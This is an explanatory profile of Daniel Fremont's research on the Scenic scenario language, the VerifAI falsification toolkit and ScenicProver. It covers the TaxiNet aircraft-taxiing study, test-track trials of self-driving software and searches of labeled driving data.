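# Daniel Fremont's influence through Scenic, his teaching and his group at UC Santa Cruz

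## What Scenic and VerifAI do, and how they began

Daniel J. Fremont is an associate professor of computer science and engineering at UC Santa Cruz, with a doctorate in Logic and the Methodology of Science from UC Berkeley. He works in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying a system, proving that it meets its specification, or testing it in a principled way when a proof is out of reach. He is the main maintainer of Scenic, an open-source programming language in which a short program defines a probability distribution over situations to simulate. He also helped build VerifAI, a Python toolkit that uses Scenic programs to search for failures of a system, diagnose them and retrain its learned parts. Both tools are for people who test self-driving cars, aircraft and robots that rely on machine learning. The first conference papers on them appeared in 2019.

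### Why write a situation as a program

When a car's vision system makes mistakes, its engineers usually collect more data and retrain it. This is slow and expensive because people have to drive, record and label. It may not work at all for the most important cases, such as accidents, because nobody can go out and record a few thousand of them. A simulator avoids these problems because it can produce labeled images in bulk, including images of very rare events.

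The difficulty is then deciding what to put in the simulated world. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) give the example of placing a dozen cars on a map at random, which mostly produces useless scenes, with cars facing sideways or occupying the same space. Building each scene by hand avoids this problem but yields only one test at a time. With Scenic, the user instead describes a scenario, meaning a family of related situations, and the software draws as many scenes from it as the user wants, each a specific arrangement of objects.

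### A badly parked car

The project's stock example is a car parked askew at the curb. In the current syntax, with two constraints added and the opening line that loads a map left out, it might look like this:

```
ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection
require (distance to parked) < 30
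require[0.5] (distance to parked) < 20
```

The first line creates the ego car, which is the car under test and the viewpoint for the camera. The line doesn't specify a position, so Scenic by default places the car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The second line picks a random point on the stretch of curb visible from the ego car, and the direction of the road there. The third picks an angle between 10 and 20 degrees, to the left or right with equal chance. The fourth and fifth place a second car half a meter out from the curb, turned by that angle away from the direction of traffic.

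In the phrase "left of spot by 0.5", half a meter is the gap between the curb and the near edge of the car, but a simulator needs the position of the car's center. The center depends on the car's width, which depends on the model of car, which is itself random. Scenic identifies these dependencies and evaluates them in a workable order. In an ordinary programming language, the user would have to do this by hand for every new way of placing a car.

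The last two lines are constraints. The first is a hard constraint, so every scene must have the parked car within 30 meters. The second is a soft constraint, which Scenic enforces with probability 0.5 for each scene, so at least half of the scenes have the car within 20 meters. Scenic also applies some hard constraints by default, such as the rule that two objects may not overlap. Early versions also required every object to be visible from the ego car, but Scenic 3.0 dropped this default.

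So far nothing moves. The 2019 language described only still scenes, and version 2.0 added behaviors over time. The Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* tutorial takes up the same example, with the badly parked car now pulling into the road as the ego car approaches. A behavior for that could read:

```
behavior PullOut(trigger):
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
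```

Adding "with behavior PullOut(15)" to the parked car makes it wait until the ego car (the car under test) is 15 meters away and then drive off along the lane. At every time step, Scenic sends each agent's chosen action (throttle, steering, brake) to the simulator, which works out the physics and returns the new positions and speeds. The parked car can therefore react to what the ego car does instead of following a trajectory fixed in advance. Behaviors can also interrupt one another, so a user can add emergency braking to a stock lane-following behavior without rewriting it. A user can also require that a condition hold at every step, or at least one step, and Scenic throws away any simulation that breaks the rule.

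### Drawing scenes that satisfy the constraints

Scenic finds valid scenes by rejection sampling. It draws values for everything random in the program, checks the constraints, and starts again if any fails. The accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution that the program defines, but the rejected draws are wasted. If a share *p* of draws satisfies the constraints, a valid scene takes 1/*p* draws on average. At 5% that is 20 draws, though about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power 20) the first 20 draws all fail. If the constraints contradict each other, the sampling never ends.

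Pruning cuts the waste by having Scenic remove positions that cannot work before it draws any. A car 1.8 meters wide that must stay on the road cannot have its center within 0.9 meters of the road's edge, so Scenic shrinks the region from which it draws the center. If two cars must be close together at a given relative angle, Scenic discards stretches of road that have no suitably angled stretch nearby. The 2020 paper *Scenic*, by Fremont, Kim and colleagues, is an extended version of the first paper and added a rule for moving objects. Under this rule, a car that must reach an intersection within 10 seconds, at no more than 15 meters per second, has to start within 150 meters of it.

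None of these rules removes a valid scene, so the distribution stays the same. Suppose pruning removes two thirds of the draws, all of them invalid. The share of valid draws then rises from 5% to 15%, and the average number needed per scene falls from 20 to about 7. The developers measured roughly the same reduction, a factor of three or more, on scenarios that needed at most several hundred draws and a few seconds per scene. A few seconds per scene matters little for a set of training images but adds up in a large test campaign, and discarding a finished simulation wastes far more time than discarding a draw.

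### How VerifAI searches for failures

Scenic on its own produces situations without regard to how the tested system copes with them. VerifAI uses the system's performance to guide which situations to try next. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) built it around falsification, an automated search for simulated runs in which the system breaks its specification. The specification states precisely what the system must do, for instance that the car must always keep more than 5 meters from crossing traffic.

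A round begins when a sampler picks a scene, either from a Scenic program or from ranges the user lists directly. The simulator runs the system in that scene and records what happens. A monitor then turns the record into a score. For the 5-meter rule, a natural score is the smallest distance during the run, minus 5. A run whose smallest distance was 7 meters scores 2, and one whose smallest distance was 3 meters scores −2, a violation. A numerical score is more useful than pass or fail because near misses can guide the search.

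Passive samplers spread their tests over the space regardless of the score, while active samplers use it to guide later tests. Cross-entropy sampling, for example, shifts the distribution toward values that gave low scores, and Bayesian optimization uses the scores so far to choose a promising next point. VerifAI stores each failure as a row in an error table, with one column for each feature of the scene (positions, colors, speeds). An engineer can look through the table for what the failures have in common, or use it to generate new training images and retrain the faulty component.

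In one of the first demonstrations, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to start changing lanes 15 meters from them. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the color of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Falsification is good at finding faults like this, which people are unlikely to anticipate even though they are obvious once seen.

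Fremont and colleagues later used the driving simulator CARLA to test a basic driving program that had a planner and a controller but no vision. The program had to turn right at an intersection while another car ran a red light. They ran 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, varying the intersection, the other car's speed and when the light changed. The program broke the 5-meter rule in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on the other. It failed most at intersections with four-lane legs and a turning radius of about 6.5 meters, where both cars often merged into the same lane.

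Those percentages describe the scenario as written. They are not accident rates for real roads, where a car seldom runs a red light just as another one turns. If a search finds no failure, that shows only that this sampler did not find one in that number of simulations, and a failure may still exist.

### The car-detector experiment of 2019

The main evidence in the first Scenic paper concerns the training of squeezeDet, a small neural network from 2017 that draws boxes around cars in road images. Fremont and colleagues rendered their scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They measured the network's precision, the share of its boxes that match a car, and its recall, the share of cars it finds.

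They first trained the network on 4,000 images from loosely specified scenarios with one to four cars, then tested it under set conditions. Precision was 85.7% at noon in sunshine and 72.8% at midnight in rain, while recall was similar (94.3% and 92.8%). The result is unsurprising, but the test required changing only the time and weather in the program.

In the second and more important test, the baseline was 5,000 images from "Driving in the Matrix", a data set that other researchers had made by taking screenshots while the game's own drivers wandered about. Precision was poor when one car partly hid another, so they wrote a short Scenic program for that case and replaced 250 of the images (5%) with its output. They averaged the results over eight training runs.

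| Training images | Precision, original test set | Recall, original test set | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Matrix | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| 4,750 Matrix, 250 Scenic | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on the overlapping cars rose by six points, with no loss on the original test set. Results varied a good deal between runs, and the small gain in recall could easily be noise. Average precision, a separate measure that is standard for detectors, improved more clearly, from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2 on the overlapping cars, and did not change on the original set.

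The last test started from a single mistake, an image of one car that the network detected as three. The researchers wrote nine variations of the scene, each holding some features fixed while others varied, and generated 150 images from each. Changing the car's model and color helped most, and changing the background helped least. Closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also contributed to the error, and for cars close to the camera, the car's model made little difference. The researchers then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images with scenes of close cars. Precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Replacing the same number with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original image lowered precision to 78.7%, but this was a weak comparison because all 400 copies came from one picture.

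Every test image in these experiments came from the game, so the experiments don't show how the retrained networks would have done on photographs. The game also has no usable map, so the researchers reconstructed one from an overhead picture, and they had to remove by hand the scenes that put cars on sidewalks. The experiment still holds up reasonably well as a demonstration of method, because images generated from a few lines of code for a known weak spot helped more than the same number of ordinary images. The figures, however, apply to a detector of that period.

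### Who made what

Scenic began in Sanjit Seshia's research group at UC Berkeley, and a technical report from Berkeley described an early version in April 2018. Scenic's *Credits* page names Fremont, Tommaso Dreossi, Shromona Ghosh, Xiangyu Yue, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia as the initial developers. Fremont is first author of the 2019 paper and of the journal article that followed. VerifAI came from the same group. Its seven authors were all at Berkeley at the time, and three of them, Dreossi, Fremont and Ghosh, contributed equally.

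The team had dispersed by the time the journal article, *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2022), was published. Fremont was at Santa Cruz, Dreossi at the company insitro and Ghosh at the self-driving car company Waymo, while the other four authors were at Berkeley. Edward Kim, one of those four, made major contributions to version 2 of Scenic, and later contributors built most of what is new in version 3.0. The credits page now describes Scenic as "primarily maintained by" Fremont. Both tools are on his account on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and both had new releases in May 2026.

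## Trials on a Boeing taxiing system and a test track, 2020 to 2022

The first experiments with Scenic and VerifAI used systems that the researchers had chosen or built themselves, and every test ran in a simulator or a video game. Two studies from 2020 tested the tools under more demanding conditions. In one, the researchers used a flight simulator to search for failures in a prototype, supplied by Boeing, that steers an airplane along a runway. In the other, they repeated simulated cases on a test track with a real self-driving car. Fremont, by then at Santa Cruz, was first author of both.

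### Boeing's taxiing system

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. A camera on the right wing faces forward. A neural network estimates from each image how far the plane is left or right of the runway's centerline and how many degrees it points away from that line. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

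In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues worked with two Boeing researchers, Dragos Margineantu and Denis Osipychev, to test TaxiNet. Boeing supplied the network and the requirement but did not reveal which images it had used for training, so the academic team had no hints about where the gaps might be. After the team drew its first conclusions, Boeing disclosed the training settings, and the academics trained their own copy and repeated the experiments on it. The figures below are for that copy, though the first round gave qualitatively the same results.

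The researchers wrote the requirement as a formula in Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for stating what must hold at which times. In many runs they started the plane up to 8 meters off the centerline, where it would have violated the requirement immediately. For those runs they used a weaker specification that required the plane to come within 1.5 meters of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and then stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

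One Scenic program described normal operating conditions in the flight simulator X-Plane. It picked a random time between 6 am and 6 pm. Two thirds of the runs had no rain and any of six cloud types, from clear to stormy, while the rest had rain and only cloud types that occur with rain. The plane started up to 2,000 meters down the runway and up to 30 degrees off course, which always left it enough time to reach the centerline. The team had also varied a tire mark on the runway but stopped because it made almost no difference.

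In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the weaker specification only 55.2% of the time, and the plane left the runway completely in 9.1% of runs.

To find out why, the researchers plotted the results against each condition. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed about 1,350 to 1,500 meters down the runway, where the plane typically ended up some 30 meters outside the limit. According to the airport map, another runway crosses there, and in the simulated images the crossing hid the centerline and the edge markings.

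The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness couldn't be the problem, since the system did very well at noon. The researchers noticed in the images that the plane's own shadow appears shortly after noon and then moves across the picture, and that clouds make it much fainter. They wrote a new Scenic program that kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day, and ran it with and without shadows in X-Plane. Without shadows, the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

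To find which part of the system was at fault, they then gave the controller the plane's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The plane met the specification in every failed case they reran, so the failures came from the network rather than the controller.

For retraining, the team kept the training settings and the size of the training set the same and changed only the images. They trained the first new version on random scenes from the same Scenic program that had exposed the failures. For the second, they used VerifAI's Halton sampler, which spreads scenes more evenly over the range of conditions. For the third, they raised the share of scenes set around the crossing from 20% to 50%, and the share set in the first 400 meters of the runway, another weak spot, from 20% to 35%.

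| Version of TaxiNet | Runs meeting the weaker specification | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the simplest step, training on a wide range of conditions. This was partly to be expected, because the new training images came from the same program as the test runs. The wider training did fix the problems with time of day and clouds. Using the diagnosis of the crossing added only about three points. The third version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still strayed by several meters there, and it did worse than the other two on the rest of the runway.

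The researchers also kept the training set from the first retraining and added 20% more images. Extra random scenes raised the success rate from 82% to 85%. Images resembling the failures that VerifAI had found left it at 82%, and images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%. Adding a small amount of hard cases had helped in the 2019 car-detector experiment, so whether this remedy works depends on the system.

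Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, and called TaxiNet "a simple prototype not intended for deployment". All the runs took place in X-Plane, so the study doesn't show how either version would steer a real airplane. It provides much stronger evidence about diagnosis, because the team started without knowing the training data, found the shadow problem, and confirmed the cause with a controlled test.

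### From the simulator to a test track

The second study examined the question the Boeing study had left open, using a car that turns right while a pedestrian crosses. In *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of slides on the group's work, Seshia (2021) explains the focus on pedestrians by noting that they accounted for 17% of US traffic deaths and that their deaths had risen by 53% in a decade.

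The test car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. AAA, the American motoring organization, contributed its test site, GoMentum Station in Concord, California, and equipment including a robotic platform for moving test dummies. LG Electronics contributed its driving simulator, and the team added a virtual copy of the track to it so that Apollo could drive on the same roads in simulation and at the test site.

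VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations of a Scenic program for the turn, and about 2% of them broke the safety specification. Track time is scarce, so the team selected seven cases to repeat with the real car. Some had failed in simulation, one with a collision, some had been marginally safe, and others had been safe by a wide margin.

Cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 62.5% of runs on the track, including one with a collision. Cases that were safe in simulation were also safe in 93.3% of track runs, and none of the exceptions involved a collision. Seshia gives the second figure as 93.5%, and the poster by Fremont and Seshia (2021), *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives it as 95%. The smallest whole numbers that fit 62.5% and 93.3% are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15, which would make 23 runs in all.

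The percentages are rough because there were so few runs. If the counts are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15, the 95% confidence intervals are about 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and 68% to nearly 100% for the safe ones. Even these intervals are too narrow, since the runs were repeats of only seven cases. Still, the simulator was useful for choosing what to test. Only about one in fifty simulations picked at random would have been unsafe, while most track runs of the cases chosen as unsafe were unsafe.

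The 93.3% result for safe cases is less reassuring than it sounds, because only about 26 of the 1,294 simulations were unsafe. If the track percentages held for all the simulations, about 16 of those 26 cases would be unsafe on the track, as would about 85 of the nearly 1,270 safe ones. The figure of 85 is probably too high, since the team deliberately included marginal cases among the seven. But even with a much lower rate of misses, there could be more real failures among the cases that were safe in simulation than among the unsafe ones.

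Engineers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for mismatches in either direction between a system's behavior in simulation and in the real world. The gap has at least two sources. Simulated sensor data differ from real data, so the software may detect a pedestrian in one and miss the same pedestrian in the other. Simulated physics also differs from real physics, and in a turn close to a person, a small difference in speed or timing can determine whether a run counts as safe.

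Seshia attributes the car's failures to perception, because Apollo lost track of the pedestrian several times. Fremont and Seshia likewise conclude that driving software may perform differently on synthetic and real sensor data. This explanation is plausible, but a few runs of one maneuver are not enough to determine how much of the gap between simulation and track results comes from the sensors.

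### The IEEE challenge

In 2021 the group entered a contest, run by the engineering society IEEE (2021), to test Apollo in LG's simulator. Infotiv (2021), a company on another team, counted 119 entrants and 13 finalists. In *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021) wrote ten scenarios based on a report by the US road safety regulator, and scored Apollo 6.0 on distance to other vehicles, time to collision, progress and lane keeping. Apollo got stuck at stop signs, hit a car it was following, and did not react to pedestrians that its own display showed. Every parallel-parking run broke the distance rule, but the rule required 5 meters between the centers of any two cars, which is hardly possible when parking beside others. Simulation was so slow that half an hour yielded only 51 to 76 runs per scenario and sampler, too few for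 the active sampler to show an advantage.

Nobody tested these failures on a track. As with any simulated failure, the fault might lie in the simulation, or Apollo might ignore a real pedestrian too. Rebuilding each case at a site like GoMentum would settle the question, but that is slow and expensive.

### Searching real recordings for a simulated failure

The group next looked for the same situation in existing data. Developers of self-driving cars have large collections of real camera and lidar data in which people have labeled every car and pedestrian. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021, presented in 2022), Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, including Fremont, proposed using a Scenic program to search this data. If a pedestrian detector fails in simulated scenes from a program, the developer can run it on the real images that match the program.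 If it fails on those as well, the problem is probably real. If it does well, the simulated failure may be an artifact.

The method needs an exact definition of a match. Kim and colleagues count a labeled image as a match if the program could have generated that arrangement of objects, however unlikely it may be. Take a program with an ego car on the road and a second car 4 to 10 meters ahead of it, outside any intersection. The algorithm works through the label in the order in which one feature depends on another:

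1. It checks that the ego car's recorded position lies on a road.
2. It fixes that position and checks that the recorded heading is one the program allows there.
3. It asks whether any distance between 4 and 10 meters would put the second car where the label has it, and then checks that car's heading.
4. It checks the remaining constraints, here that the second car is not in an intersection.

At each step the algorithm turns the question into equations and inequalities and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether they have a solution. One impossible value is enough to rule out a match. Checking everything at once would give the same result, but the formulas soon become too large to solve.

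By default, Scenic points a car exactly along the road. A real car is always a degree or two off, so a program written for simulation could reject nearly every real image when used as a query. The researchers therefore allowed 15 degrees of deviation either way in their own queries.

The algorithm also has to match cars in the image to cars in the program. With two cars in the program and five in the image, there are 20 possible assignments, and any objects left over don't prevent a match. The number of assignments grows quickly, reaching 40,320 with eight objects in each.

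To test the matching, the researchers took 700 images of Boston from the public data set nuScenes, each with at most four labeled objects. Three people searched the images for five kinds of scene, and the researchers kept only the matches all three agreed on.

| Scene | Matches by all three people | Matches by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing the ego car's path | 5 | 7 |
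| Ego car driving against traffic | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles going each way on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image the people had agreed on, plus 20 more. Twelve of these were real matches the people had missed. The other eight were false matches caused by incorrect labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in the intersection instead of on the sidewalk. The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scene type, while a person needed about an hour for all five, so on a set this small it saved labor but not time.

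These experiments cover only the matching. Kim and colleagues did not run a detector on the matching images and compare its failures with those in simulation, so the paper does not measure the sim-to-real gap. They consider that step straightforward. Running the detector is easy, but interpreting the result is harder for several reasons.

A match covers only what the labels record, which in nuScenes was each object's position, heading and type. In one of VerifAI's early demonstrations, a network overlooked traffic cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. A query of these labels could find cones in front of a vehicle but could not specify the vehicle's color, so a detector's success on the matching images would be little evidence that it avoided this failure. Failure rates in simulation and on real images are also hard to compare, because the matching images need not follow the program's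 distribution. For example, the simulated pedestrians might be mostly close and those in the real images mostly distant.

Rare situations are also a problem because recorded data seldom contain them. The search for cut-ins found none in 700 images. Developers can use an empty result to decide what to record next, as the researchers point out, but the simulated failure remains unconfirmed.

The 2021 method also handled only still scenes, which suits a detector but not the turning car on the track. In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025), Kim, Shanker and colleagues, again including Fremont, extended the method to behavior over time. Their algorithm turns each behavior in the program into a diagram of states, such as following a lane or changing lanes, with conditions for moving between them. It then steps through the recording and tracks every state that each car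 could be in. Suppose the program has a car change lanes at a random distance between 1 and 15 meters from an obstacle. At 10 meters, the car could be either following its lane or changing lanes, so the algorithm keeps both states. If no state fits what a car did, that stretch of the recording is not a match.

On 20 short nuScenes videos, the algorithm was right 80% of the time. Two general-purpose AI models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, scored 60% and 45% from the video alone, though they had the harder task of also identifying the objects involved. The algorithm's errors again came from the labels for what each car was doing, which another neural network had supplied. In one video, that network's label changed from a left turn to a right turn while the car was turning left. Searches with many objects remained slow, and those with eight ran past a 10-second limit.

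Toyota and Nissan helped fund the 2025 work, but the authors were all at universities and, like the earlier team, tested only the search. Even with better labels, a recording cannot react to the system under test. Developers can check whether the software notices a recorded pedestrian, but if it decides to brake, the recorded car keeps driving. A physical test is still the more direct check for failures that depend on what the car does next, as in the right turn at GoMentum. Kim and colleagues wrote that researchers do not yet understand well how differences between real and synthetic data affect systems built on neural networks.

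## The Santa Cruz group, its students and its tutorials

Most of Fremont's co-authors on the trials and the searches of recorded data worked at Berkeley or at companies. His own group at UC Santa Cruz is small. Its undated members page, as it appeared in April 2026, lists three doctoral students (Andreas Gittis, Kay Vargas and Eric Vin) and three master's students (Maciej Buszko, Ethan Makishima and Lucas Radovan). It also lists three master's graduates but no doctoral graduates, so apparently none of Fremont's doctoral students had finished by then. Edward Kim completed a related doctorate at Berkeley in 2023 with the dissertation *Simulation-Based Testing, Validation, and Training with Probabilistic Programming*. Seshia and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli chaired his committee, and Fremont was a member.

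Two of the three master's theses, both from 2024, are about Scenic. Mary Zlateva connected it to the drone simulator AirSim, and Po-Hao Chen used it to train and debug a robot arm that learns by trial and error. *Scenic for ROS* (Torfah, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind, in which a simulated arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Falsification showed that targets just behind the obstacle were the hardest. The third graduate, Ellen Kalvan, wrote a thesis on the card game Hanabi but also worked on the group's entry to the IEEE challenge.

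The group also works on "algorithmic improvisation", which concerns systems that behave randomly but provably stay within set limits. Fremont's list of papers at UC Santa Cruz describes Scenic as an outgrowth of this broader project. Gittis and Vin were joint first authors of a 2022 paper on the theory of algorithmic improvisation.

### Scenic 3.0

Until version 3.0, Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a box. This worked well enough for cars on a road, but not for a robot vacuum under a table, because the two boxes overlap when seen from above and Scenic rejected every such scene as a collision. *GzScenic* (2021), a paper by outside researchers on generating scenes for the robot simulator Gazebo, notes that Scenic could not arrange objects in three dimensions.

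Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues removed this limit in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023). Vin is the first of the ten authors. The group's page lists the second and third, Shun Kashiwa and Matthew Rhea, as undergraduates. Fremont is fourth, followed by the Berkeley developers of the earlier versions.

In the new version, an object can have any shape that a triangle mesh can describe. Scenic checks whether the meshes touch, so a vacuum can fit between the legs of a table and a chair can be tucked under it. These checks are slow, so Scenic first runs quicker ones that settle the easy cases, which makes sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster.

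The third dimension also made some of the old phrases ambiguous. If an airplane in the air is "facing toward" a runway, its nose could be level or point down at the runway. Scenic 3.0 keeps "facing toward" for the level case and adds "facing directly toward" for the other. On a steep road, a car placed 10 meters ahead of another would end up inside the hill, while "on road" alone would not fix the distance. Users can now combine the distance with "on road", and Scenic first finds the point 10 meters ahead and then moves it vertically onto the road.

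Scenic used to treat any object within the camera's field of view as visible, even if a building stood in the way. It now traces rays from the camera to the object to detect such obstructions. In earlier versions, hidden cars could be wrongly labeled as visible in training data, and users had to remove those images by hand.

The students also extended the rules that a user can impose on a simulation over time. For anything beyond "always" or "at least once", users of Scenic 2 had to write a small program, which took eight lines for a rule about the order in which three cars enter an intersection. Scenic 3.0 accepts any formula in Linear Temporal Logic, a notation with words such as "always", "next" and "until". One of the paper's examples concerns a car that crosses in front of the ego car:

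```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

Scenic then keeps only simulations in which buildings hide the crossing car until it is less than 75 meters away. These are the hardest cases for a vision system because little time remains to brake.

The last major change was to the parser, the part of the software that reads a program and works out its structure. The old one rewrote Scenic code as Python and passed it to Python's parser, so error messages often pointed to the wrong place and new syntax was hard to add. In *Rewriting the Scenic Compiler*, a 2021 course project, Vin wrote the first complete formal grammar of the language after asking Fremont many questions. The work exposed ambiguities, and one fix was to put the word "new" before each object, as in "new Car". The released parser uses a different tool from the course project, and its grammar extends Python's.

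To demonstrate the new geometry, the researchers tested a simulated iRobot Create, a robot vacuum, in a furnished room. The specification required it to clean at least a third of the room within five minutes. They scattered between 0 and 16 toys on the floor and ran 25 simulations for each of six settings. The average score fell as the number of toys rose, and with 16 toys the vacuum failed in 11 of 25 runs (44%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 24% to 65%.

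### ScenicProver: from tests to a claim about the whole system

Testing alone cannot prove a system safe, and falsification does not estimate how common failures are. A full proof is usually infeasible because it would have to cover every possible situation, including anything a neural network might do. With *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, November 2025), a tool from the group and its partners, a user can make a claim that is stronger than test results alone but weaker than a full proof, in the form "with confidence *c*, the system meets its specification in at least a share *p* of the situations that this Scenic program describes".

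The first step is to divide the system into components and write a contract for each. A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is what the component assumes and *G* is what it guarantees. A simulated run satisfies the contract if *G* holds or *A* does not. For example, a laser sensor's contract might assume that it isn't raining or snowing and guarantee an accurate distance. If it rains, the run satisfies the contract whatever the sensor reports.

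The main example is a simplified automatic braking system that must keep a car more than 5 meters from the car ahead. It has these contracts:

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The estimated distance is within 0.1 meters of the true one | Proof in some conditions, simulation in the rest |
| Speedometer | The speed reading is correct | Assumption |
| Control | The car brakes fully if the estimated distance is too short | Proof |
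| Brakes | Full braking reduces the speed by a fixed amount | Assumption that this holds in at least 99% of runs |

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence. For tests, it draws *n* independent situations from the Scenic program, simulates them and counts how many satisfy the contract. The standard Clopper-Pearson interval turns this count into a lower bound on the true share of situations that satisfy the contract. If all *n* runs succeed, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001 to the power 1/*n*, which is about 99.3% for 1,000 runs.

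The user can write a proof that a component always satisfies its contract, which the proof checker Lean then verifies. This works only for components written in a small part of the language that has arithmetic but no loops, so it suits a short safety rule much better than a neural network. The user can also assume a contract, with a stated probability and confidence, if a manufacturer's specification or an outside test supports it.

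ScenicProver combines the results by adding the maximum failure rates. If perception meets its contract in at least 95.59% of runs and the brakes meet theirs in at least 99%, one or the other fails in at most 4.41% + 1% = 5.41% of runs, so both contracts hold in at least 94.59%. This allows for the worst case, in which the failures never coincide. The confidence levels are multiplied, assuming the pieces of evidence are independent, and 0.999 × 0.999 gives about 99.8%. A further proof in Lean shows that the car keeps its distance if all the components meet their contracts.

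Most of the improvement over ordinary testing comes from perception. The system takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. In the example, the radar's manufacturer guarantees accuracy if the car ahead is at least 1.8 meters wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees it in clear weather. If both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 meters of the truth, and so is the median, whatever the camera's reading. ScenicProver can count these situations as successes without simulating them. They make up about 35% of the total, so all the computing time goes to the other 65%.

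In eight hours this produced 5,519 valid samples. Of these, 1,876 met both sensor conditions and needed no simulation. ScenicProver simulated the other 3,643, and perception violated its contract in 197 of them. For comparison, Vin and colleagues spent another eight hours testing perception in all conditions, without the sensor guarantees. They simulated 3,594 valid cases and reached a final bound of 91.55%. With the guarantees, the bound passed 91.55% within 15 minutes and ended at 94.59%.

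The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in wind and must stay more than 1 meter from the wall and the floor. It estimates its position using satellite signals and a camera combined with motion sensors. The rated conditions for the sensors and flight controls cover 53% of situations. After eight hours, the bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing the whole drone, both at 99.9% confidence. No run failed in either analysis, so the bounds differ because ScenicProver could count 3,718 runs after simulating 1,738, while ordinary testing had 1,752. This cuts the highest failure rate consistent with the results by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

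The researchers wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took a long time. For the drone, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to prove from the contracts, and Lean checks each proof and rejects mistaken ones. The user still has to check that the contracts describe the right requirements.

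Breaking up the system also reduces retesting. When developers retrain a neural network, earlier tests of the whole system no longer count, but with separate contracts they need to repeat only the tests that involve the new network.

ScenicProver only partly answers the objection about testing. The bound applies to the mix of situations in the Scenic program, so a dangerous situation that the program rarely produces has little effect on it. The result also depends on its assumptions. If the radar is less accurate than its manufacturer promised, the 35% of situations that nobody simulated can no longer be counted as safe. Vin and colleagues state that the result is sound only for the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

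The examples are also easier than a real car or drone. The braking contract covers speeds only up to 5.4 meters per second, about 19 kilometers per hour. The camera stands for a machine-learning system, but the simulation models it as the true distance plus a little random noise, and models the drone's sensors similarly. Neither example therefore includes a trained network, the kind of component that makes these systems hard to verify. The comparison in the braking example may also favor the new method, because an error of more than 0.1 meters counts as a failure even if the car keeps its distance. Direct tests of the distance might have given a higher bound than 91.55%. The drone comparison doesn't have this problem, and the gain there is smaller. Vin and colleagues plan a more detailed study of a real system.

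### Webinar and conference tutorials

Fremont and his collaborators have also taught the tools outside the degree program, starting with a webinar on August 20, 2020. The first half, *Scenic and VerifAI* (Seshia, Kim and colleagues, 2020), introduced the tools and the test-track study for industry, academia and regulators. The speakers were Seshia, Kim, Fremont and Atul Acharya of AAA. The second half, a tutorial with the same title (Seshia, Kim and Fremont, 2020), taught participants to describe still scenes, from the badly parked car to a traffic jam written in fewer than 20 lines. Fremont then taught them to set up a search for failures, write behaviors and combine small scenarios into larger ones. In one worked example, a car ahead repeatedly stops and starts, and the same program runs in two different driving simulators.

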